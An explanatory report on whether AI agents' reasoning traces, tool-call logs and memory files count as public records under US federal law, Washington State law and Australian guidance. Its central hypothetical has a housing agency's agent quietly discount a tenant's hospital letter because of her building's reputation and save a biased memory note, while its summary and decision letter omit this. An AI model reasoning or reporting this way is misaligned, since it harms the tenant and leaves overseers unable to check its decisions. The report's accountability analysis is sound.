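# Public records law and the preservation of AI agent reasoning traces

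## What are reasoning traces and agent memory, and what do public records laws require?

Public records laws govern the information that government bodies produce and collect in their work. They require officials to document what they do, keep the documents for a set time, and release many of them to people who ask. Government bodies now use AI systems that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some of those systems save notes to read again in later tasks. This writing can be directly relevant to why an agency refused someone a benefit or a permit. An AI system that works through a case this way leaves a file, at least for a while, whereas a human official's silent thinking leaves nothing for the law to cover. Lawmakers and archivists therefore now have to consider whether the law should require agencies to keep that file and show it to the public.

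### Text before the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model writes working text before its answer, whereas an ordinary chat model starts its answer with the first token. Researchers call this working text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* lists planning, using tools, inspecting alternatives, and recovering from ambiguity as its uses.

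Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, gives a small example of why it helps. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Before answering 21, the model writes out the steps of Euclid's algorithm: dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly. Without this text, the model would have to do all three divisions before writing its first word. On harder tasks, the model also uses the trace to try an approach, check intermediate results and abandon an approach that fails.

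Users once got similar text from ordinary chat models by telling them to think step by step. Developers of reasoning models instead train them to write a chain of thought first, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, an outside check gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely. The check can be a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or a second model trained to grade, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

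*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard training method, which rewards a model only for a correct final answer and so reinforces any trace that ends in one. This method does not test faithfulness, meaning how accurately the trace reports the factors that produced the answer.

Agencies that use the newest models have little choice about whether those models produce reasoning traces. Users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, and according to OpenAI's documentation, the same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A Claude model may still skip the trace on a simple request, but the model, not the agency, determines when that happens.

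The customer receives a different text from the one the model wrote. The raw trace is the reasoning as the model produced it, and a trace summary is a shorter version rewritten for users. Anthropic never returns the raw trace in readable form, although the customer pays for every token of it. A second model writes a summary, and the newest models by default return an empty field instead. Each block of reasoning also comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer's software passes back at the next step so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. An agency that saved everything such a service sent it would therefore have encrypted text that it could not read and, at most, a summary.

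### Tools and memory

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as search, databases or code. The model only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and the inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as more text, which the model reads before continuing. A tool-call log is the list of these requests and their results. Between calls, most current models write further reasoning about what the last result means and how to respond to it.

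*ReAct* (2022), an early paper on alternating reasoning with tool use, distinguishes actions from thoughts, or reasoning traces. An action goes out to the agent's environment and brings back an observation, while a thought does not affect the environment and brings back nothing. This distinction matters for record-keeping. If an agent queries a tenant database or sends a letter, the database or mail system may well hold its own evidence of the event, but a reasoning step leaves no such evidence. Once the trace is gone, investigators can list what the agent did but can only guess at the text between those actions.

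Some newer Claude models also write progress updates, usually a sentence or two on what the agent has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching, not as reasoning. But they arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning, and under one common display setting the customer's software cannot tell the two apart, so someone who asks an agency for "the reasoning" might get a mixture of both.

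A model can work only with the text in its context window and carries nothing over when a session ends, so developers give agents somewhere to save information. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, divides agent memory by how long it lasts. Short-term memory holds the current conversation and active reasoning traces. Systems typically discard it when the task is done, sometimes after moving the important parts into long-term storage. Long-term memory persists across sessions and holds accumulated knowledge, past interactions and user preferences. Under this scheme a reasoning trace is a kind of memory, but the term "agent memory" usually refers to the lasting kind, meaning notes or files that an agent saves and reads again in later steps or tasks.

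Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes how an agent can use saved notes. When a developer turns the tool on, the service adds an instruction to every request telling the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume that its context may be lost at any moment. In the worked example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. The model requests the directory listing, and the developer's software returns the names of two files, one on service guidelines and one on refund policies. The model opens the guidelines, which include a rule to call customers by their first names, and follows them in helping with the ticket. The rule came from an earlier note rather than the user's request, so only the memory file and the log show its source.

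The agent can also edit, rename and delete its files. An edit overwrites the old wording, which survives only if the customer's storage keeps earlier versions. Some products keep these versions for the customer. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes shared stores in which a log attributes each memory to an agent and a session, and developers can restore an earlier version or redact the history. For the simpler tool, where the customer controls the storage, Anthropic recommends periodically deleting memory files that haven't been accessed in a long time. A federal agency that followed this advice might unlawfully destroy a record, even though the practice is sensible for a software company.

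### Four duties under US federal law

Whether it is unlawful depends on several rules that people tend to treat as one "records law". US federal law requires agencies to document decisions, retain records, destroy them only under an approved schedule, and disclose them on request. These four duties are separate, so an agency can comply with one and violate another. The first three are in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, in chapters that lawyers usually call the Federal Records Act. The duty to disclose is in Title 5, in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

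Section 3101, reproduced in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*, requires the head of each agency to "make and preserve" records that adequately document the agency's organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures and essential transactions. The records must also contain the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of the people directly affected by the agency's activities. Because agencies must make records as well as preserve them, an agency that decides a case and writes nothing down may violate section 3101 even if it has destroyed nothing.

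*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in government, starts from the existing expectation that agencies compile the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choices. It argues that the reasons for a frontier AI's decision exist, "if anywhere", in activation patterns (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), which people cannot currently interpret. The paper concludes that AI-assisted administration needs a new kind of record.

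If that is right, a reasoning trace cannot by itself be the record of why the system decided as it did. But that is a severe standard, and nobody holds human officials to it. Their written reasons serve as the record even though their neurons are no easier to read. For section 3101, it is probably better to ask whether the file is good enough to protect the person affected. A trace might help with that even if it doesn't fully account for the computation.

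The duty to retain records comes from the word "preserve" in the same phrase and from section 3105, which requires agency heads to set up safeguards against the removal or loss of records. The duty covers only what counts as a record. Section 3301, in the National Archives' *Disposal of Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 33)*, defines a record as recorded information, in any form, that meets two conditions. A federal agency must have made or received it, under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did or because the data in it are informative. The definition excludes library and museum material kept for reference or exhibition, and duplicates that an agency keeps only for convenience.

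A reasoning trace meets the first part of the definition because it is "recorded information". Congress adopted that phrase in 2014 and expressly included information that people create, manipulate, communicate or store digitally. The phrase replaced a list that began with books, papers and maps and ended with "other documentary materials", as the notes in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* show. The other parts are harder to apply. An agency may not have "made or received" a text that a company's model wrote on the company's own servers and never sent in readable form. Whether a trace is "appropriate for preservation" is a judgment, and careful records officers could disagree about it.

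The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can settle such a disagreement because section 3301 makes the Archivist's determination binding on all federal agencies. So far, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) takes the position that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

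Section 3314 forbids agencies to destroy federal records or give them away except by the procedures in chapter 33. The main procedure is the records schedule, an approved rule on how long an agency keeps records of a given type and when it may destroy them. The agency proposes a period, and the Archivist considers whether the records will still have enough administrative, legal, research or other value to justify keeping them after it ends. After a notice in the Federal Register and a chance for public comment, the Archivist may authorize disposal. The Archivist also issues general schedules for types of record common to several agencies. If an agency's schedule conflicts with a general one, the shorter period applies, subject to an exception elsewhere in Title 44.

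A duty to retain a record rarely means keeping it forever. The chapter sets no general minimum retention period, so a trace could qualify as a record and still be kept only briefly. A text that is not a record needs no retention schedule, and the agency may delete it at will.

The separate duty to disclose comes from FOIA, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. Any person may request records without giving a reason, as long as the request reasonably describes them. The agency normally has twenty working days to decide, and it may refuse under nine exemptions. Three seem likely to matter for AI material: trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal privacy, and internal memoranda that the agency could withhold in litigation. This last exemption includes the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold advice and opinions that precede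 a decision.

Even when an exemption applies, the agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. It must also release any nonexempt parts it can reasonably separate. If the requester sues, the agency must justify the withholding, and the judge may inspect the records in private.

FOIA has its own, almost circular definition of a record as information that would be an agency record under the Act when an agency maintains it in any format. The definition also covers such information when a contractor maintains it for the agency for records management. It does not include the phrase "appropriate for preservation." Deciding whether a trace is a record under section 3301 therefore does not settle whether it is one under FOIA.

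The U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* most clearly illustrates the gap between keeping records and disclosing them. Henry Kissinger transferred notes of telephone conversations he had as Secretary of State to the Library of Congress, which is not an agency under FOIA. Journalists and other requesters sued, and the lower courts ordered the Library to return the notes to the State Department so that the department could process them for release.

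The Supreme Court reversed that order. It reasoned that an agency can "withhold" only what it possesses or controls, and the Department no longer possessed or controlled the notes when these requests arrived. FOIA requires agencies to provide access to documents they have created and kept, but doesn't require them to create or keep any. The requesters lost even though the Court was willing to assume that Kissinger had removed the notes unlawfully.

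The requesters could not sue under the records acts either. The Supreme Court held that the acts give private parties no right to sue and leave enforcement to officials. In Kissinger's case, the Archivist had asked for the notes, Kissinger had refused, and the government had not sued. Under section 3106 as it now stands, if the head of an agency fails to act within a reasonable time, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to sue and must tell Congress about the request. The section still gives requesters no part in the process. The Court left open what should happen if an official deliberately moved a document out of an agency's hands to defeat a request, and whether private plaintiffs have any remedy against administrators who breach a duty to enforce the records acts.

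A person who wants to see a reasoning trace can request it under FOIA, but whether the trace still exists depends on the records laws in Title 44, which that person cannot enforce. If an agency's software discards its traces at the end of every task and the request comes a week later, the agency has most likely not violated FOIA. It may have violated the Federal Records Act, but only if the traces were records.

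All of this is federal law. States and other countries define "record" in their own statutes, so a trace that falls outside section 3301 may fall within a state's definition, and vice versa. The four duties are still worth considering separately in any jurisdiction.

### A housing appeal

In a hypothetical case, a federal housing agency uses an AI agent to review appeals from tenants who have lost a rent subsidy. One tenant, who lives in a building called Alder Court, lost hers because her income papers were due on March 1 and arrived on March 20. She appeals and encloses a letter from a hospital that discharged her on March 6. The agent reviews the appeal and drafts a reply, which a caseworker reads and signs. The work leaves six items behind.

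| Item | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The caseworker's instruction to review the appeal under the agency's good-cause rule for late papers and to draft a decision letter, with the tenant's file attached. |
| Raw trace | Several pages of working text. The agent counts nineteen days of delay, finds that the hospital stay accounts for the first five, and looks for an explanation of the other fourteen. It then writes: "Notes say medical letters from Alder Court are often unreliable. Give this one little weight." |
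| Trace summary | Two sentences for the caseworker: the agent compared the dates, considered the medical evidence and notes on earlier appeals, and found no good cause. |
| Tool-call log | Five calls, with times and results: open the tenant's file, retrieve the good-cause rule, read the memory file on earlier appeals, save the draft letter, add a line to the memory file. |
| Memory entry | The new line: "Alder Court: another late appeal with a hospital letter, denied. Check medical letters from this building closely." |
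| Decision letter | One page. The papers were nineteen days late, the hospital stay does not explain the whole delay, and the tenant may seek further review. The letter contains nothing about Alder Court. |

The ground stated in the letter is real and might have been enough on its own for the tenant to lose the appeal. The raw trace does not prove that the building's reputation changed the outcome, but it is the only one of the six items that connects that reputation to this tenant's evidence. The summary reduces the point to "notes on earlier appeals". The log shows that the agent opened the memory file and what the file contained, but not how the agent used it. The memory entry now includes this denial as one more reason for suspicion, and it will still be in the file when the next tenant from Alder Court appeals.

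The tenant has the letter but doesn't know about the rest. Does the agency have to keep the trace, or may it let it disappear when the task ends? If a copy still exists when she asks for it, may she or anyone else read it?

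## Are reasoning traces already records under existing law?

No court has settled whether the housing agency must keep the trace. Steve Zansberg, a media lawyer quoted in Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026), found that no court had yet published a decision applying FOIA or a state records act even to officials' conversations with chatbots. The National Archives issued a memorandum on AI materials to federal agencies on August 21, 2026, but it does not mention reasoning traces. Under its tests, a trace that the agency has saved is probably a record. If so, the rules on destruction probably forbid the agency from deleting this particular trace immediately after the letter is produced. Both conclusions are open to dispute and depend on how the agency has set up its software.

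### How the National Archives reads the definition

The definition in section 3301 depends on the terms "made", "received", "preserved" and "appropriate for preservation". In the memo, the National Archives explains what each means for AI.

Information is "made" if an agency, its employees or its contractors create or record it in the course of official duties. The underlying regulation, *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) in the Code of Federal Regulations, refers only to "agency personnel", which an AI agent is not, but it applies whatever method the personnel use. A caseworker who hands an appeal to an AI agent has therefore arguably made what the agent writes, much as an official who talks into a dictation machine has made the recording.

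An agency has "received" information if its staff, or someone acting for them, accept or collect it. The National Archives says that text passively retained by a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily received unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. That could exclude many traces that stay with a vendor. For now, suppose that the housing agency runs the model on its own servers and saves everything.

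Information is "preserved" when the agency files, stores or otherwise maintains it systematically. In the memo's example, staff in a FOIA office must keep, in each case file, the prompts they used to search for records with AI. The agency may later need those prompts to describe the search in a formal declaration.

"Appropriate for preservation" extends the definition to material that an agency ought to keep but has no policy on. Under the regulation, the agency must judge whether such material is worth keeping for its information or its evidence of agency activities. The memo emphasizes whether the agency determines that it needs the material for legal or business reasons. The tenant's trace could meet the regulation's test but not the memo's, because the line about Alder Court is evidence of what the agency did, whether or not the agency sees any need to keep it.

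The National Archives then lists six factors for officials to consider: whether the agency used the information in official business, relied on it in making decisions, circulated it, integrated it into agency systems, controlled it, or must keep it for some other business or legal reason. The factors have no weights, and no minimum number has to be present. Each agency has "principal responsibility" for applying them, and the memo's examples are labeled only as "likely" or "likely not" records. The memo does not look like one of the Archivist's binding determinations.

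In its memo, the National Archives describes only the software itself, such as Gemini or ChatGPT, as likely not a federal record. Text that an agency produces with ChatGPT can still be a record if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* confuses the two by stating that uses of these programs are likely not federal records.

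The memo's closest analogue to a reasoning trace is the audit trail, a log of a user's queries and results. An employee who turns on this feature as a memory aid has probably created a personal file, which is not a federal record. An agency may also log everything its employees do in an AI system. The National Archives says that "mere retention" of such a log within the system doesn't establish that it is a record, but it becomes one if the agency captures and uses it, for example in an investigation.

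In one scenario, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper, with the audit trail switched on in case she wants to look back. Her assignment then changes focus, and she never uses the answers, shares them or captures them in an agency system, so they are likely non-records. In another scenario, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, captures the log of that person's AI use and investigates. The log has become a record because the agency's filing rules require it to store such reports in the investigative case file.

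In both scenarios, a person asks questions and a system answers them. The five common uses listed in the memo (research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions) likewise begin with a user's instruction. None of them involves an agent that chooses which files to open, decides how much to trust a document and saves notes for the next case. The National Archives has said it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

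### Applying the memo to the housing appeal

The caseworker did give an instruction, so the memo applies at least partly to the tenant's appeal. The table shows how the memo's tests would probably apply, assuming the agency has saved all six items on its own systems.

| Item | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Record | The caseworker wrote it for official business, and the agency saved it. |
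| Raw trace | Probably a record, but disputable | The agent produced the draft letter from it, but no employee read it. |
| Trace summary | Record if the caseworker relied on it | It went to an employee to help her decide whether to sign. |
| Tool-call log | Perhaps not yet a record | It resembles an audit trail, which becomes a record when the agency captures and uses it. |
| Memory entry | Record | The agent will consult it in later appeals. |
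| Decision letter | Record | It states the agency's decision and went to the tenant. |

The agency clearly controlled and stored the raw trace, and nobody circulated it. Whether the agency *used* the trace or *relied* on it depends on whose use counts. The caseworker read the draft letter but never opened the trace, while the agent produced the draft from its own earlier text in the trace. If an agency assigns an agent to weigh a tenant's evidence, it seems odd to claim that the agency did not rely on the weighing.

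The agency could reply that an unread trace is just another audit trail, which the system retained and nobody acted on. But an audit trail is a by-product, and the employee in the white-paper scenario would have received the same answers with logging switched off. The trace was part of how the system produced the letter, which might have been different without the line about Alder Court.

Under section 1222.16, the regulation on non-record materials, an agency that cannot clearly determine whether material is a record should treat it as one by default. In the memo, the National Archives refers agencies to this section but does not repeat the default. The default may well decide the question for raw traces, because the six factors were not written for them and competent records officers will disagree.

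The memory entry is easier to classify. It is not a personal file, even though it resembles one of the memo's examples, the rough notes that an employee keeps as reminders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Records; General* (2009) defines personal files as materials that belong to an individual and that nobody uses to conduct agency business. The Alder Court note belongs to no individual, and the agent uses it to decide appeals.

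### Could the agency destroy the trace once the letter exists?

The National Archives has approved a general schedule, GRS 5.2, for material that agencies need only briefly, and the memo cites it as the rule for some AI records. The memo describes a *transitory* record as one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency may destroy it when it no longer needs it. An *intermediary* record is one used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later record exists. The trace seems to fit this second description closely, since the agent used it to write the letter, which now exists.

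The schedule itself, the National Archives' *GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records Revision* (2023), is stricter than the memo. An intermediary record must exist for the "sole purpose" of creating a later record. The agency must also not need it to meet legal or financial duties, to start, support or evaluate a decision, or to "provide evidence of decision-making". The restriction on decision-making also applies to transitory records. An agency may destroy an intermediary record when the final record is complete or the business need ends, *whichever is later*. The memo leaves out the "sole purpose" condition, the restriction on decision-making and the "whichever is later" rule.

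Agencies get their legal authority to destroy records from the schedule, so an agency should follow its full wording, not the shorter description. That wording also appears to be current, since the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), which the department updated in August 2026, still has the introductory statement that these records do not document significant decisions or actions.

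The tenant's trace probably doesn't meet the conditions. She may seek further review, and a reviewer evaluating the decision would need to know why the agency gave her hospital letter little weight. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) lists dictation recordings, drafts without substantial changes, and "routine or rough calculations" as examples of intermediary records. But early versions fall outside the schedule if they contain information that the final record does not capture, such as annotations that demonstrate decision-making. The trace's count of nineteen days of delay is a rough calculation, but the line "Give this one little weight" is much more like an annotation that demonstrates decision-making, and the agency's decision letter contains nothing similar.

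A housing official could argue that the law requires only evidence of the decision, and that the letter provides it. This is a good argument for many appeals. If the agent only compared dates and applied the rule, the letter contains everything of substance and the trace could be deleted. But the agency cannot tell these appeals from the tenant's without reading the traces, so if it deletes every trace when it sends the letter, it will destroy some that the schedule does not cover.

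It might instead keep the traces of all benefit decisions with the case files. That would fit another principle in the memo, that the retention period depends on the product and the use of AI is "secondary". A trace would then last as long as the file on the appeal it helped to decide.

Quick deletion of the memory entry is even harder to justify. The entry exists to guide future appeals, so creating a later record is not its sole purpose, and it provides evidence of how the agency decides them. The housing agency would need another schedule that covers the memory file. Until the National Archives approved one, the agency would have to treat the file as permanent and could not destroy it, because federal regulations require this for any record without an approved schedule. If the entry were not a record, the agent could overwrite it at any time.

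### The duty to leave an adequate account

The tenant has a better argument under section 3101, which separately requires the agency to document its decisions, than under the definition of a record. She can ask whether the agency's file would be adequate without the trace.

In its memo, the National Archives quotes the U.S. Code's section 3101, *Records management by agency heads; general duties*, but omits the second half of the sentence, which is about protecting the rights of the people affected. The memo partly makes up for this later by including those rights in a list of what agency policies must protect. The same list includes documenting decisions that officials reach electronically. Neither item is named in the six factors, though the factor about legal obligations may cover them.

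Agencies already keep files to explain decisions like this one. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Compiling a Decision File and an Administrative Record*, for instance, employees should keep decision files for matters such as permits, and each file should show a reasoned decision-making process. If someone challenges the decision in court, the agency starts with that file to prepare the administrative record. The housing agency's file would contain the tenant's papers and a letter about nineteen days, but no explanation of why a letter from a hospital counted for so little.

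The agency could fix this without keeping the trace. A caseworker who read it could add a signed note explaining how the agency had assessed the medical evidence. Section 3101 requires an adequate account of the decision but does not specify what kind of document it must be. If nobody writes such a note, the trace may be the only account, whatever its faults. This will happen more often as agencies give more work to AI agents.

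The working-files rule in section 1222.12 also makes the trace harder to protect. An agency must maintain drafts, rough notes and similar materials as records if they were made available to other employees for official purposes, such as approval or comment, and contain unique information that helps to explain the agency's decisions. The raw trace contains such information, but the caseworker saw only the summary, which does not mention Alder Court. The rule therefore protects the summary better than the text that would help the tenant. If the software had shown her the full trace, it would probably have met both conditions, so whether the rule applies could depend on a display setting.

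The rule makes sense for human officials. An official's private notes are usually a first attempt at reasons that the official will later write out and sign, and a reviewer can still question the official after the notes are gone. Once an agent has finished its task, a reviewer has no equivalent option, because a new session could write an explanation but would start without the earlier text.

A trace that fails the working-files test may still be a record under the general definition. But failing the test gives the agency an argument that the trace is not a record, and the memo strengthens that argument by listing uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts as examples of non-records.

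### Criticism and defence of the memo

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight. The six factors partly support this worry, because several of them depend on what the agency chooses to do with the material, such as capturing it, sharing it or moving it into another system. An agency that saves less will have fewer records, and nobody outside it will know what it could have saved.

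Marcum (2026) made the similar point in a social media post that prompts count as federal records only if they are on agency systems. He also noted that the public seemed to have had no opportunity to comment. The notice-and-comment procedure in Title 44 applies to records schedules, but the memo is guidance on interpreting the Act. A comparable dispute has reached the White House, where a separate statute on presidential records applies. Dille (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of the president's use of AI.

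The best defence of the memo is that its use-based test is a reasonable way to apply the preservation condition Congress put in the statutory definition of records. Most of what employees type into chatbots is trivial, and treating all of it as records would make the useful files hard to find. The factors still cover AI material that affects a decision, and section 3101 still applies in full.

This is convincing when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email. It is weaker for agents, because the test depends on important material eventually reaching an official. An employee who relies on an AI answer has to copy it, forward it or act on it, and any of these steps can make it a record. An agent can rely on its own reasoning without any official handling the text. The National Archives could fix much of this by adding one sentence stating that an agency relies on material when its agent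 does.

### Washington State's broader definition

State law can lead to a different result from the same facts. Washington's Public Records Act defines a public record as a writing that contains information relating to the conduct of government or the performance of its functions, and that a state or local agency prepared, owned, used or retained. The Act does not require the material to be appropriate for preservation.

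In the leading case on automatic logs, Jefferson County's firewall and a companion program logged every contact between the county's more than 300 computers and the internet. The software kept each day's logs for 13 months before overwriting them. Nobody at the county had ever reviewed the logs, and the county described the logging as an unwanted function of the software. When Mike Belenski requested the logs, the county argued that they could not be public records because it had never used them, and the trial court agreed.

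Chief Judge Johanson (2015) rejected that argument for the Washington Court of Appeals in *Mike Belenski, Appellant V. Jefferson County, Respondent*. County employees used the internet to do their jobs, so the logs contained information about the conduct of government. The court held that the Act has no "use" requirement for records that government employees create with government computers and software in their assigned work. Earlier cases had treated material as a public record only if an agency used it, but those cases concerned documents from outside parties, such as an accounting firm's financial statements.

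In Washington State, the logs were public records even though the county had "virtually ignored" them, but if a federal agency kept and ignored the same logs, they would probably not be records under the National Archives memo.

The decision is a strong precedent for treating a reasoning trace on a local agency's own server as a record. Software wrote the county's logs too, without any employee asking it to, which weakens an objection the agency's lawyer might raise, that the court was discussing the work of employees and an agent is not one. The precedent is weaker if an outside company's model writes the trace on the company's machines, because the agency could then cite the earlier cases to argue that it never used the text.

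Officials and advisers in the state have already applied similar reasoning to chatbots. The Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats an AI interaction, meaning the input and output, as a public record for retention purposes if it relates to public business. A trace comes between the input and the output, so there is some room to argue about whether this guidance covers it. *Open the Pod Bay Doors*, from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments, extends the Jefferson County decision to saved prompts. Schwabe, a law firm that advises the state's ports, concludes only that prompts *might* be public records.

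Agencies may lawfully delete some public records. MRSC compares a log of prompts to a browser history, which Washington agencies may delete once they no longer need it. However, an agency must produce any record that exists on the day a request arrives, even if its retention period is over. The Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) bases a record's retention period on its content and purpose. Records of using AI as a sounding board are transitory, while records of using it to develop an ordinance follow the schedule for that work. By the same logic, reasoning used in denying an appeal should follow the schedule for appeals. A tenant in Washington would have a better claim to the trace than a tenant in the federal program, but she should still request it quickly.

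### Guidance based on capture or reliance

The US Army, which is subject to the Federal Records Act, adopted a more demanding procedure a year before the memo. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) requires the people responsible for a system to capture "all aspects of the AI interaction", including input, output, iteration, feedback and adaptation. They must then identify which elements are official records, compare them with the retention schedules, and document how they classified them. The guidance doesn't mention reasoning traces, but "all aspects" and "iteration" are broad enough to include them.

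Under the National Archives memo, whether material is a record depends partly on whether anyone has captured it. Army staff capture material first and classify it afterwards, so they cannot avoid deciding whether something is a record by leaving a log switched off. This approach produces a large store of text that someone must secure and sort. The Army guidance is also ambiguous, because another passage requires staff to retain all user interactions "as official records", which would leave little to classify.

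The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Records Management & Artificial Intelligence* advises state agencies to keep more supporting records the more they rely on an AI system's decision-making. Those records include prompts, source data, testing documents and the criteria that show how the system reached its outputs. Indiana warns against keeping everything, which it calls "a strategy for chaos", a phrase Washington's archivists also use. An agency that followed this approach could discard the record of a brainstorming session and keep the trace of a benefit appeal.

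The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* comes closer to the housing case. It advises agencies to treat generative AI systems as "autonomous agents", not merely as tools. AI-generated content that an Australian government agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record from the start, so the dispute is about how long to keep it. Agencies may destroy routine drafts and most prompts when they no longer need them. They must keep outputs they rely on as the main evidence of a decision, particularly if a person has barely reviewed them.

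Under guidance for Australian agencies, an agency whose AI system makes decisions with little human oversight should document as far as possible how the system makes decisions, both in general and in individual cases. The guidance does not list reasoning traces among the supporting records to keep, but a trace is an obvious candidate for documenting an individual decision. The agency still has to assess the risk itself, and an official who thought rent appeals were routine could reach a different answer from one who considered what the tenant could lose.

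Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* warns the state's agencies that generative AI systems are not recordkeeping systems, so staff must capture any records elsewhere. Under the Australian national guidance, an agency that decides it needs certain prompts and inputs as evidence but cannot retain them may have to reconsider whether to use AI for the task. An agency that applied the same principle to reasoning traces would need to find out before signing a contract whether the vendor would provide them.

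## Who holds traces and memories, and can an agency obtain them?

So far, the housing agency has run its model on its own servers and saved everything. But an agency that wants one of the strongest models usually has to rent it and send each case to computers run by the model's developer or a cloud company. The agency gets back the draft letter and the tool requests, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not supply the raw trace with their standard services. Agent memory is easier to obtain because the agency either stores it or can export it, but the text of that memory keeps changing.

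### What the provider sends back

By default, OpenAI returns no readable reasoning. Developers can request a summary, though some must first verify their organization. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes a similar arrangement, in which Google bills customers for the full trace but sends at most a summary.

| Provider | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted copy |
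|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not returned | On request | Returned by default if OpenAI is not storing the response |
| Anthropic | Not returned | On request for the newest models | Returned with each block of reasoning |
| Google (Gemini 3 and 2.5) | Not returned | On request | Attached to each reasoning step |

A caseworker cannot reliably get around this by telling the model to copy its reasoning into the answer. Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse such a request, a refusal it labels "reasoning_extraction". The agency could ask for a statement of reasons instead, but the model would write that statement for its readers and might leave out Alder Court, as the letter did.

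A summary of a reasoning trace is hard to check without the trace itself. In an example from OpenAI, a model names the capital of France in one short sentence, but the summary of its reasoning is much longer and mentions the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, which the answer doesn't do. A reader cannot tell from the summary how much of the raw trace was about that idea.

Saved logs can also contain less than they appear to. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes session logs from Anthropic's coding agent that contained only an encrypted signature in place of the reasoning. An agency that archived such logs might not discover that the reasoning was missing until someone requested them.

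The encrypted copy is still worth saving, because Anthropic can decrypt it and a contract might require the company to do so. But providers designed these copies to continue a conversation, not to last for years. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and the related Mythos 5.2 can use reasoning from Fable 5.2, and only in the account that produced it or a linked one. OpenAI drops earlier reasoning when a customer switches to another model family. After a provider retires a model, the agency may have a file that nobody can open.

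### How long the provider keeps its own copy

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It also stores the responses themselves for at least 30 days. Software can resume from a stored response with the model's earlier reasoning intact, so OpenAI presumably holds that reasoning in some form in the meantime.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the law, its usage policy or an agreement with the customer requires something else. If its automated safety systems flag a session, *API and data retention* says it may keep the content for up to two years. An agency is less likely to find a trace at Google. In 2025, Google cached what customers sent to Gemini models for up to 24 hours by default and could log suspicious prompts for up to 30 days,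 but both rules cover the customer's input, not the model's reasoning.

Thirty days is short by the standards of public records law. Suppose the tenant's letter arrives three days after the agent drafted it, and she requests the trace that same day. The agency has twenty working days to respond, or about four weeks, so its deadline falls around day 31. The provider could delete its copy on day 30, unless the agency had already asked for it or the law required the provider to keep it.

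Zero-retention terms remove even that copy. An agency might choose them to protect the medical and financial information in tenants' files. Under OpenAI's version, the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, and its service ignores any instruction to store them. OpenAI returns the encrypted reasoning to the customer, who then probably has the only copy.

Anthropic no longer offers these terms for its strongest models unless it expressly authorizes them. Since June 9, 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs from those models to be kept for 30 days. The company wants to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default, its staff cannot read the retained conversations. If the agency uses these models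 through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays there, so the agency may have to ask Amazon or Google for its own case material.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different approach, in which automated checks run across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. This is better for recordkeeping because the customer has to set up storage for the content. A federal agency would then have the material in its own systems and would need to classify and schedule it.

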